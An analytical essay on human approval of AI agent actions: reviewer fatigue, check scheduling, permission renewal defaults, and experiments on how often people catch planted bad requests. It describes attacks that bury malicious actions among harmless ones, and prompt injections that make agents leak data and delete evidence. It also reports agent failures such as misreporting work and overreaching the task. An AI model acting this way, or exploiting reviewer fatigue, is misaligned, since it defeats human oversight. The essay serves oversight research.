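The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. If the software asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it asks for approval of 26%, the reviewer remains fully reliable until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

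*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion using a model without reviewer fatigue. The model assumes that review never fails and that unreviewed errors spread. If the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. Once the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, it is best to review everything. That last result holds only if the quality of review doesn't decline over the day.

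*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review agents' code tend to approve more of it over time, with less scrutiny. Researchers who study when software should hand a decision to an expert have started to account for this kind of decline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses accuracy curves that fall with workload, whereas earlier methods assumed that the expert never tired.

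The cost of asking, like the catch rate, is not fixed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can search for missing information, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The paper proves that no rule that scores each agent's question separately can be optimal, because each answer delays the others. It also finds that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, since it loses little while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an 18–31% lower cost on average than three standard rules. The model covers requests for information and assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it doesn't account for fatigue.

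### Where to put checks in a long task

An agent filling an online shopping cart might take dozens of small steps, most of them harmless, so someone has to decide how many it may take before a person checks its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem in which the aim is to finish the task correctly in the least time.

They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, checked each step until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model follows that pattern. Each step has its own chance of going right, and after the first error every later state is wrong too. If the person has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected remaining time is

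T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could be. V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given verified step. This version assumes each kind of work takes the same time at every step, though the full model allows it to vary. Placing the next check further ahead saves confirmation time but means a longer search and more steps to redo if there is an error.

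To place the checks, the software starts at the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards. For each earlier step, it tries every possible next check and keeps the one with the smallest T. In a five-step example, the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every kind of work takes one unit of time. Once the person has verified step 1, the next checks are best placed after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the agent runs only steps 4 and 5 together, in the more reliable part of the task.

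Under the model, a 16-step image-editing task gets a check at nearly every step if the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end if it is right 99% of the time. The exact placement of checks seems to matter less than their number, at least when the steps are alike. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, checking at random points, at the best frequency, was only slightly slower than following their schedule.

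They then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent that made errors at fixed points. Each person did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. With late errors, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

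The saving in normal use is probably smaller than 13.5%, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the paper's assumed step accuracies, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

The model also assumes that a person who checks always judges correctly. In the study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A missed error would do harm that the model leaves out, because the person would treat all the earlier steps as correct and look for the fault in the wrong place.

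For consequential actions, the larger problem is that the model counts only lost time and assumes the agent can redo any mistake. That assumption works for a badly cropped image but not for an email to the wrong client, which a check one step later can't undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later work explore compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. As agents become more reliable, checking mid-task saves less time, and the remaining case for it depends on the size of L.

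How often an agent should ask for confirmation also depends on whether anyone is there to give it. Confirming a step took seconds in the study, but an agent that reaches a check at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning. In the model, the best interval between checks grows as confirmation takes longer, so if time were the only concern, most overnight jobs would run to the end without a check.

### A permission its owner no longer wants

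Suppose the company moves its customers to a new database and the Friday clean-up becomes pointless, but the agent still has permission to delete records. How long does the permission last?

Under an auto-renew default, a permission renews after each period unless the manager notices it and ends it, which happens with probability a. The permission runs for one period, and with probability 1 − a it renews and the same chance of ending applies again. Its average length in periods, R, therefore satisfies R = 1 + (1 − a) × R, so R = 1/a.

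Suppose permissions lapse by default, and let r be the chance that the manager reflexively clicks "Continue" on a permission they would have ended after a moment's thought. By the same reasoning, the average run is 1/(1 − r).

If r is 0.97, the unwanted permission lasts about 33 periods on average, the same as under auto-renew with a = 0.03, even though the manager has answered dozens of renewal notices. That is nearly three years with monthly renewals and more than eight with quarterly ones. A lapse default shortens the life of unwanted permissions only if 1 − r is greater than a.

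The 0.97 matches the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, but the comparison is rough because r covers only permissions that the owner would drop after thinking about it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and warned that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

Even if the manager doesn't read renewal notices carefully, a lapse default has the advantage that silence ends the permission. If the manager answers only 60% of the notices and says yes to 97% of those, the renewal probability r is about 0.58 and the unwanted permission lasts about 2.4 periods on average.

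For the same reason as with single prompts, asking more often is not always safer. If the manager gets monthly notices and renews 90% of unwanted permissions each time, those permissions last ten months on average. If quarterly notices get more attention and the manager renews only 50%, they last about six months. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off: re-authorizing too often causes fatigue and encourages people to give broad "remember my approval" grants, while re-authorizing too rarely leaves old authority in place.

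### When a wanted permission lapses

The silence that ends unwanted permissions also ends wanted ones. Suppose an unwanted permission costs B a month, mostly in risk, and a wanted one stays wanted for W months. Each monthly renewal costs c to answer, and there is a chance u that nobody answers in time. An accidental lapse then costs K before the owner restores the permission. Ignoring the small cost of answering notices for unwanted permissions, a lapse default is worthwhile if

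B × [1/a − 1/(1 − r)] > W × (c + u × K)

Suppose a = 0.03, r = 0.6, W = 24, c = $0.25 and u = 0.05. If an accidental lapse costs $50, the lapse default saves money when the unwanted permission costs more than about $2 a month. If an accidental lapse costs $1,000, perhaps because the agent runs the payroll, that threshold rises to about $39 a month. If r is 0.97, the left-hand side is zero, and a lapse default loses money however dangerous the permission is.

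The harm from a lapse depends on how soon somebody notices it. Choi, Laibson and colleagues show, for retirement savings, that a default far from what people want can leave procrastinators better off, because it pushes them to act. If a daily sales report stops arriving, its owner will restore it the same day, but the owner of a nightly backup may not find out it has stopped until they need it. A lapse default therefore suits jobs whose absence people notice. Other jobs need a prominent warning or a second person to answer the notice.

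### Uneven attention and uneven periods

The renewal model uses one value of a for everybody, which can give badly misleading answers. Suppose half of all owners have a 50% chance of noticing an unwanted permission each month, and the other half have a 1% chance. Using the average chance of 25.5% gives an expected duration of about four months. The actual average is 51 months, because permissions last two months in the first group and 100 in the second. Most of the risk comes from a minority of permissions that last for years, which are easy to overlook when using the average chance of noticing.

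This matters when borrowing estimates from other settings. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) fit a model of the same form to ten subscription services. The monthly chance of an active choice averages 0.18 across the services and ranges from 0.04 to 0.50. An unwanted subscription would last, on average, between five and six months at 0.18 and 25 months at 0.04.

The periods may not be independent either. Somebody who renewed without reading last month is likely to do so again. Attention can also fade. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) assumes that people find it harder to keep a cancellation in mind the further away it is. As an illustration, if the chance of noticing started at 20% and halved every period, about 65% of unwanted permissions would never end, whereas a constant 20% chance would end them after five periods on average.

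People may also know that a default is wrong for them and still put off changing it. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a model of enrolment in company pension plans, employees compare the bother of acting now with the loss from waiting each period, and they act sooner when the loss is larger. This offers less protection with agents than with pensions, because a risky permission usually looks harmless until something goes wrong. Reminders may not help much either. Of 123 employees who answered a survey about their retirement savings, 3.3% enrolled over the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer.

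A third rule in the same paper sets no default and requires people to choose. It works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. For an agent, the software could require the manager to choose "continue" or "end" before starting any other task. That would prevent accidental lapses but not reflexive renewal.

Finally, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an old authorization should still count after a change to the model, its memory or the stage of the task. If a permission is much more likely to become unsuitable at such moments, a renewal notice is more useful then than on a fixed date. Software can easily detect a new model version, but it would have more trouble detecting that the company had bought a competitor. A deletion list twenty times the usual length would be a good clue to the purchase.

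## Controlled experiments on people approving agent actions

Whether an approval gate is worth its cost depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. Three experiments from 2026 planted bad requests among an AI agent's proposals and found catch rates from 14% to 76%. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the break-even loss for a single prompt is about $2,060 at the lowest catch rate and about $370 at the highest.

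### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the largest experiment, which produced the lowest figure. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers with its automated reviewer, the model that decides most requests in auto mode, on the same commands.

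The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
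| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A natural compromise is to have a model screen every action and a person review whatever it lets through. If the testers had done that second check and given the same answers, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the 89.0% of the automated reviewer alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were presumably hard for both to recognize. A person who sees only a few screened requests might check each one more carefully, or might trust the screening and check less carefully.

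The testers' catch rate also fell with the number of prompts they had already answered, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking quickly from the start.

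Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If Anthropic had kept every tester that fresh, the catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%.

With 1,053 people, chance has little effect on the overall result (95% interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). It is less clear whether the result applies to people working on their own code, because the testers had none to lose and could reasonably assume that a research vendor's test environment would survive a bad command. The testers' skill also matters, because they had to understand a command to judge it. They are described as professional testers in the text of the announcement but as "paid developers" in a chart caption from Anthropic.

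Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked safe actions in this comparison, so it's hard to tell whether the testers couldn't recognize danger or were reluctant to refuse anything. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which would suggest weak judgment but still better than clicking at random.

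Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial reason to want people to do badly. It did not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. Even so, the difference between 14% and 89% is too large for a modest bias in the design to explain fully.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

People who don't write software may need a different kind of control from prompts full of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether they could protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants all lived in the United States, and none of them worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up. The assistant proposed 18 actions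 in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

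| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate for overreach that reached a person | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second column measures the participants' performance, not the model's. Yan had the model decide all 18 actions before the study began. It let eight of the necessary ones run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in this group therefore still made the final decision on every case of overreach, but with eight fewer harmless prompts to answer. They did no better than people who answered all 18. This is some evidence against the idea that removing safe prompts sharpens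 attention, though 18 short prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, they stopped 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also stopped about 15 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

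Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The assistant attempted overreach 245 times across the group. "Never" rules stopped 31 of these attempts, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, so about 90% of the overreach that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

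For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which probably looked like a careful middle choice, and only 10 chose "never". "Never" would have worked better, because both of the assistant's actions in that category were overreach and it would have blocked nothing useful. But participants could not know which requests were coming, so keeping the decision open was reasonable at the time.

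This group approved two-thirds of the overreach it saw, while people with no rules approved 40%. Selection explains part of the gap, because somebody who set "never" for private information would probably have refused those prompts, and the rule kept those refusals out of the count. But selection can't account for the whole gap, since 60% of this group's overreach still went ahead if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals and the 15 automatic runs as approvals.

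Writing a rule may make people feel they have already taken precautions, or a prompt that appears under their own rule may look expected and therefore fine. Yan's data don't show whether either explanation is right. People often went against what they had said earlier. Before the task, participants answered questions about similar actions, and the rule-writers later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind to which they had answered "never". Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control didn't indicate how well they were protected.

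Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it had too few completed sessions. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the rules group stopped 25 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, so the extra recruits did not create the result. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, which would be surprising if everyone had the same chance of landing in each group. One explanation is that more people quit when they had to write rules first, in which case those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

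The experiment's definition of overreach also includes a good deal of harmless behavior. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the first group approved it, perhaps because they welcomed the help. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

### What a more informative prompt adds

Unlike the previous two experiments, Hossain and colleagues' experiment varied what the prompt itself showed. It used requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name in this request are all fine, but the agent put the wrong data in the file several steps earlier.

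Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four prompt designs to decide on 12 requests, six of them bad. There were 20 people per design, so each row below is based on 120 decisions about bad requests and 120 about good ones.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
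| Also the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who see more detail may judge better, or they may just become more suspicious. Signal detection theory has a measure of judgment alone:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

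Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ rises from about 1.26 in the first design to 1.77 in the last. If the first group had only become more suspicious, until it stopped 14% of good requests, as the last group did, its catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%, but the last group caught 76%. By this rough calculation, which pools all participants' answers, about 12 of the 31 extra percentage points came from suspicion and 19 from better judgment.

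Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The further gain from replacing the log with the organized version is less certain. Both designs contained the same information, but the organized one combined the relevant steps into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. People still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions. They approved 29 of 120 bad requests with the organized version, against 39 with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People were about five seconds faster with the organized version, so it may be the better choice even if it doesn't help them catch more bad requests.

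In the most tangled cases, where the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they used the organized version or the log. The statements in the organized version were always correct in the experiment. In real use, software has to work out the consequence, and a confident but mistaken statement could mislead people who would have spotted the problem in a plain log.

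The longer prompts also took more effort. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 with the short description to 43 with the organized version. The extra effort hardly matters over 12 decisions in 20 minutes, but over 100 decisions a day, reading the prompts could use up the attention that the added information was meant to help.

Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The pattern across the four designs is consistent enough to take seriously, but 20 people per design is too few to estimate precisely how much each step adds.

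### Confidence is a poor guide

A clearer display can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology company check answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. Half the answers were wrong. Each person used both the agent's ordinary record of its steps, with screenshots, and a version that added a list of what a correct answer required, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence.

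With the new display, people who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

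The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers based the list on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark beside it. Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because the overall approach seemed sensible. With 12 participants, the effect sizes are very uncertain, and checking a finished answer is different from approving an action. But the same risk could easily arise with approvals, because a neat request that repeats the agent's mistaken account of what it is doing could reassure a manager who would have checked a messy one more carefully.

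A programming study also found high confidence among participants. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though they had been told beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

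Adding a second "Are you sure?" box would probably do little, because most of the people who missed a defect would have said yes. The time participants spent was a better sign of whether they had missed a defect than how confident they felt. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

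### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

In all of these experiments, people knew they were supposed to check something. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people who were simply trying to get a job done. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, the participant picked the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

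Each participant also saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the person acknowledged it. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Even with the alert, only 25.0% noticed something, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 8.6% with the notice.

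The alert worked best where people could check for a problem quickly and easily. In a web search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because finding the problem required much more reading.

Warnings sometimes backfired. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, and the increase tended to be larger in groups that had seen reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An approval prompt could give the same impression, since an agent that stops to ask seems careful.

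These rates don't measure how often people would catch a bad action, because participants never had to approve or refuse a particular one. Some may also have noticed a problem but forgotten it before they were questioned, or become suspicious only because of the questions. The comparison of the three warnings is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues describe three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people each but report group sizes of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. Without an explanation for the mismatch, it is safer to rely on the general finding that few people noticed than on the exact gain from each warning.

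### Why the catch rates differ

A browser game is a useful comparison for the three approval experiments, although it was not a controlled study. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are attacks. The average player missed a third of the threats over more than 40,000 plays, according to *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a blog post by the game's developer on scalex.dev.

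| | Share of requests that were bad | Requests per person | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command in a session | Sometimes more than 50 | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 18 | 59.6% | 6% |
| Yan, automated review first | 70% | 10 | 53.9% | About 11% |
| Yan, "ask" rules | 52% | About 11 | 33.2% | Not reported separately |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 12 | 45.0% | 8% |
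| Hossain and colleagues, organized by consequence | 50% | 12 | 75.8% | 14% |
| scalex.dev game | About 34% | About 10 per play | About 67% | Up to 59% for one safe command |

(The rows for Yan count only requests that reached a person.)

The number of prompts can't explain the gap between the experiments. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even when they had answered few prompts, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% with the least informative design. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% as testers answered more prompts does suggest that the number matters.

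A larger part of the gap probably comes from what people expected. Someone who has just refused two requests out of five has good reason to read the sixth. Anthropic's testers might answer dozens of ordinary prompts before meeting a single bad one, with no warning that any would be bad. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that holds up with more people, alertness after a visible failure fades very quickly.

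The share of bad requests people expect can differ from the share they get, though. In Yan's experiment, the group with 70% bad requests, the highest share, caught slightly fewer of them than the group with 39%. The participants couldn't know the share in advance and may not have worked it out over ten prompts. To separate the two, somebody would need to run the same requests with different proportions of bad ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest this as a next step and point out that real reviewers may rarely see violations.

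People's main task also differed. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and every prompt delayed it. This is closer to how most people use agents, which is one reason to take the 13.6% seriously despite the artificial setting.

Plain wording may have helped Yan's participants, since "Read your recent bank transactions" needs no technical knowledge and a shell command might. But wording can't be the whole explanation either, because players of the game judged real commands and did far better than Anthropic's testers. The players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted commands, which Anthropic also described as clearly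 dangerous. The players had volunteered for a game about spotting attacks, lost points for mistakes and could play again, which would have put them on guard.

Even within a single experiment, how often people refuse a bad action depends a lot on how visible the danger is. In the game, players approved the command "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. The name sounds like a routine report, but the command runs whatever script the project has saved under that name, and players could see in the log just above the prompt that this script sent data to an outside server. In Yan's first group, 79% of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were traveling, while 12% refused the call to the airport. An average catch rate therefore depends a good deal on which bad actions the experimenter planted.

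Reviewers can also catch more threats by blocking more actions overall. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. At work, where nearly all requests are safe, most of the actions blocked by such a suspicious reviewer would be safe.

The last difference is that no participant in these experiments could lose money, files or a job by approving the wrong thing, and nobody tested how that affected their decisions. Real stakes might make people read more carefully, although real deadlines push them to read less carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people check much more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences for them. This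 is plausible, but Anthropic's own testers faced no such consequences.

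## What usage records, interviews and surveys show

In everyday use, people refuse very few permission prompts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

As the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This is a little surprising, because a growing number of users were writing rules that let routine commands run without a prompt. Removing prompts that people would have approved should raise the refusal rate among the rest. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, people may have paid less attention, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

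OpenAI hasn't published a comparable approval rate for people, but it has published figures for its automated reviewer. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewing model, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of those (about 99%) and refused 7. Unless that model is far too lenient, most requests are fine, and a 97% approval rate is poor evidence of careless clicking.

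### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic suggests that users look harder at plans than at individual commands. They may, but several other things could produce the same contrast.

One possible reason people reject plans more often than permission prompts is that a plan bundles many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to reject it. If a plan contains 16 separate choices and a person has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a permission prompt, the person will reject about 39% of plans. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise even if people paid equal attention to plans and prompts.

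Plans are probably also wrong more often than commands. An agent writes its plan when it knows least about what the user wants, so a misunderstanding first becomes visible there. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language, while following a command may take some programming knowledge. They are also rarer, so people have less chance to get used to them. Some users ask for a plan because they intend to check it.

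Rejecting a plan may mean little more than asking for another draft. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers went back and forth with the agent over its plan, asking why it had proposed two classes or a certain folder layout. They did this early because fixing finished code takes longer. A developer who sends back two drafts and accepts the third has a 67% rejection rate, even if none of the drafts was dangerous.

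Separating these explanations would require planting the same mistake in a plan and in a command and counting how often people catch it in each. Until then, the 39% shows that people are willing to say no to an agent when doing so is easy and useful, but not that approving plans is safer than approving commands. Five of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the plan when they later reviewed the result, assuming the agent had followed it. Approving a plan may therefore make it harder to notice when the agent departs from it.

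### Most objections come after the agent has acted

People who approve nearly every command are often unhappy with the result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. After about 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

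The 46% isn't directly comparable with the 3% refusal rate, because one turn may contain dozens of commands. The 46% also depends on a model's labeling of pushback. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that people do most of their supervising after the agent has finished.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of the Stanford data that Baumann and colleagues used. It found 16,118 cases in which a user visibly objected to what the agent had done, and each case could fall into more than one category.

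| What the user objected to | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the user wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 12% |
| It went beyond the stated task | 10% |

A prompt asking permission to run a command best suits the cases in the last row, and perhaps some in the first. It does little to help the user spot faulty code or a false report that the tests passed. About 90% of the cases meant extra work for the user or less trust in the agent, but no irreversible damage, so correcting the agent afterwards was usually enough.

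Approving everything and fixing problems later isn't good enough for irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's service for outside developers. It labeled 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People who approve everything will therefore find that this works almost every time, and will get very little practice at the decisions for which it fails.

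### How people turn the prompts off

An allow-rule is a standing permission that lets matching commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, by June 2026. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any command that starts with "python", which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs. If both figures are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do practically anything their account could do.

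Other users skipped the prompts more directly. In total, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In 25% of interactive sessions, the checks were off from the start. This second figure is the better measure of how often people work with no approval step, because the 62% includes users who may have clicked "don't ask again" for only one harmless command.

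The pattern appears in more than one company's product. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, an apparent staff member wrote that most people on the stricter setting click "Run" without thinking, but gave no figures.

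In January 2026, the security company UpGuard published an analysis of the permission rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories (UpGuard, 2026). Of these files, 22.2% gave blanket permission to run the command that permanently deletes files, and 19.7% gave permission to push code to GitHub. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding something. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published theirs may be less careful than average, and UpGuard sells protection against the risks it describes. Even so, Anthropic's own figures for June suggest that its users were granting more permission by then.

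Users accept broad approval rules partly out of carelessness and partly because of how the tool offers them. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to add a rule after a user has approved several similar actions, and the rule has to be broad enough to match the next variation. A user who has just approved five Python scripts may be offered a rule that allows all Python scripts. Accepting saves time immediately, while any harm comes later, if at all. Automatic approval contributed to some of the file losses reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

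None of these sources includes data on how often people delete a rule, so the figures show that standing permissions accumulate but not how long a typical one lasts.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was above 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

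Anthropic interprets these numbers as showing that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching its work and stepping in when something looks wrong rather than by approving each step. Less reassuring explanations also fit the numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt, even if the user watches no more closely than before. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

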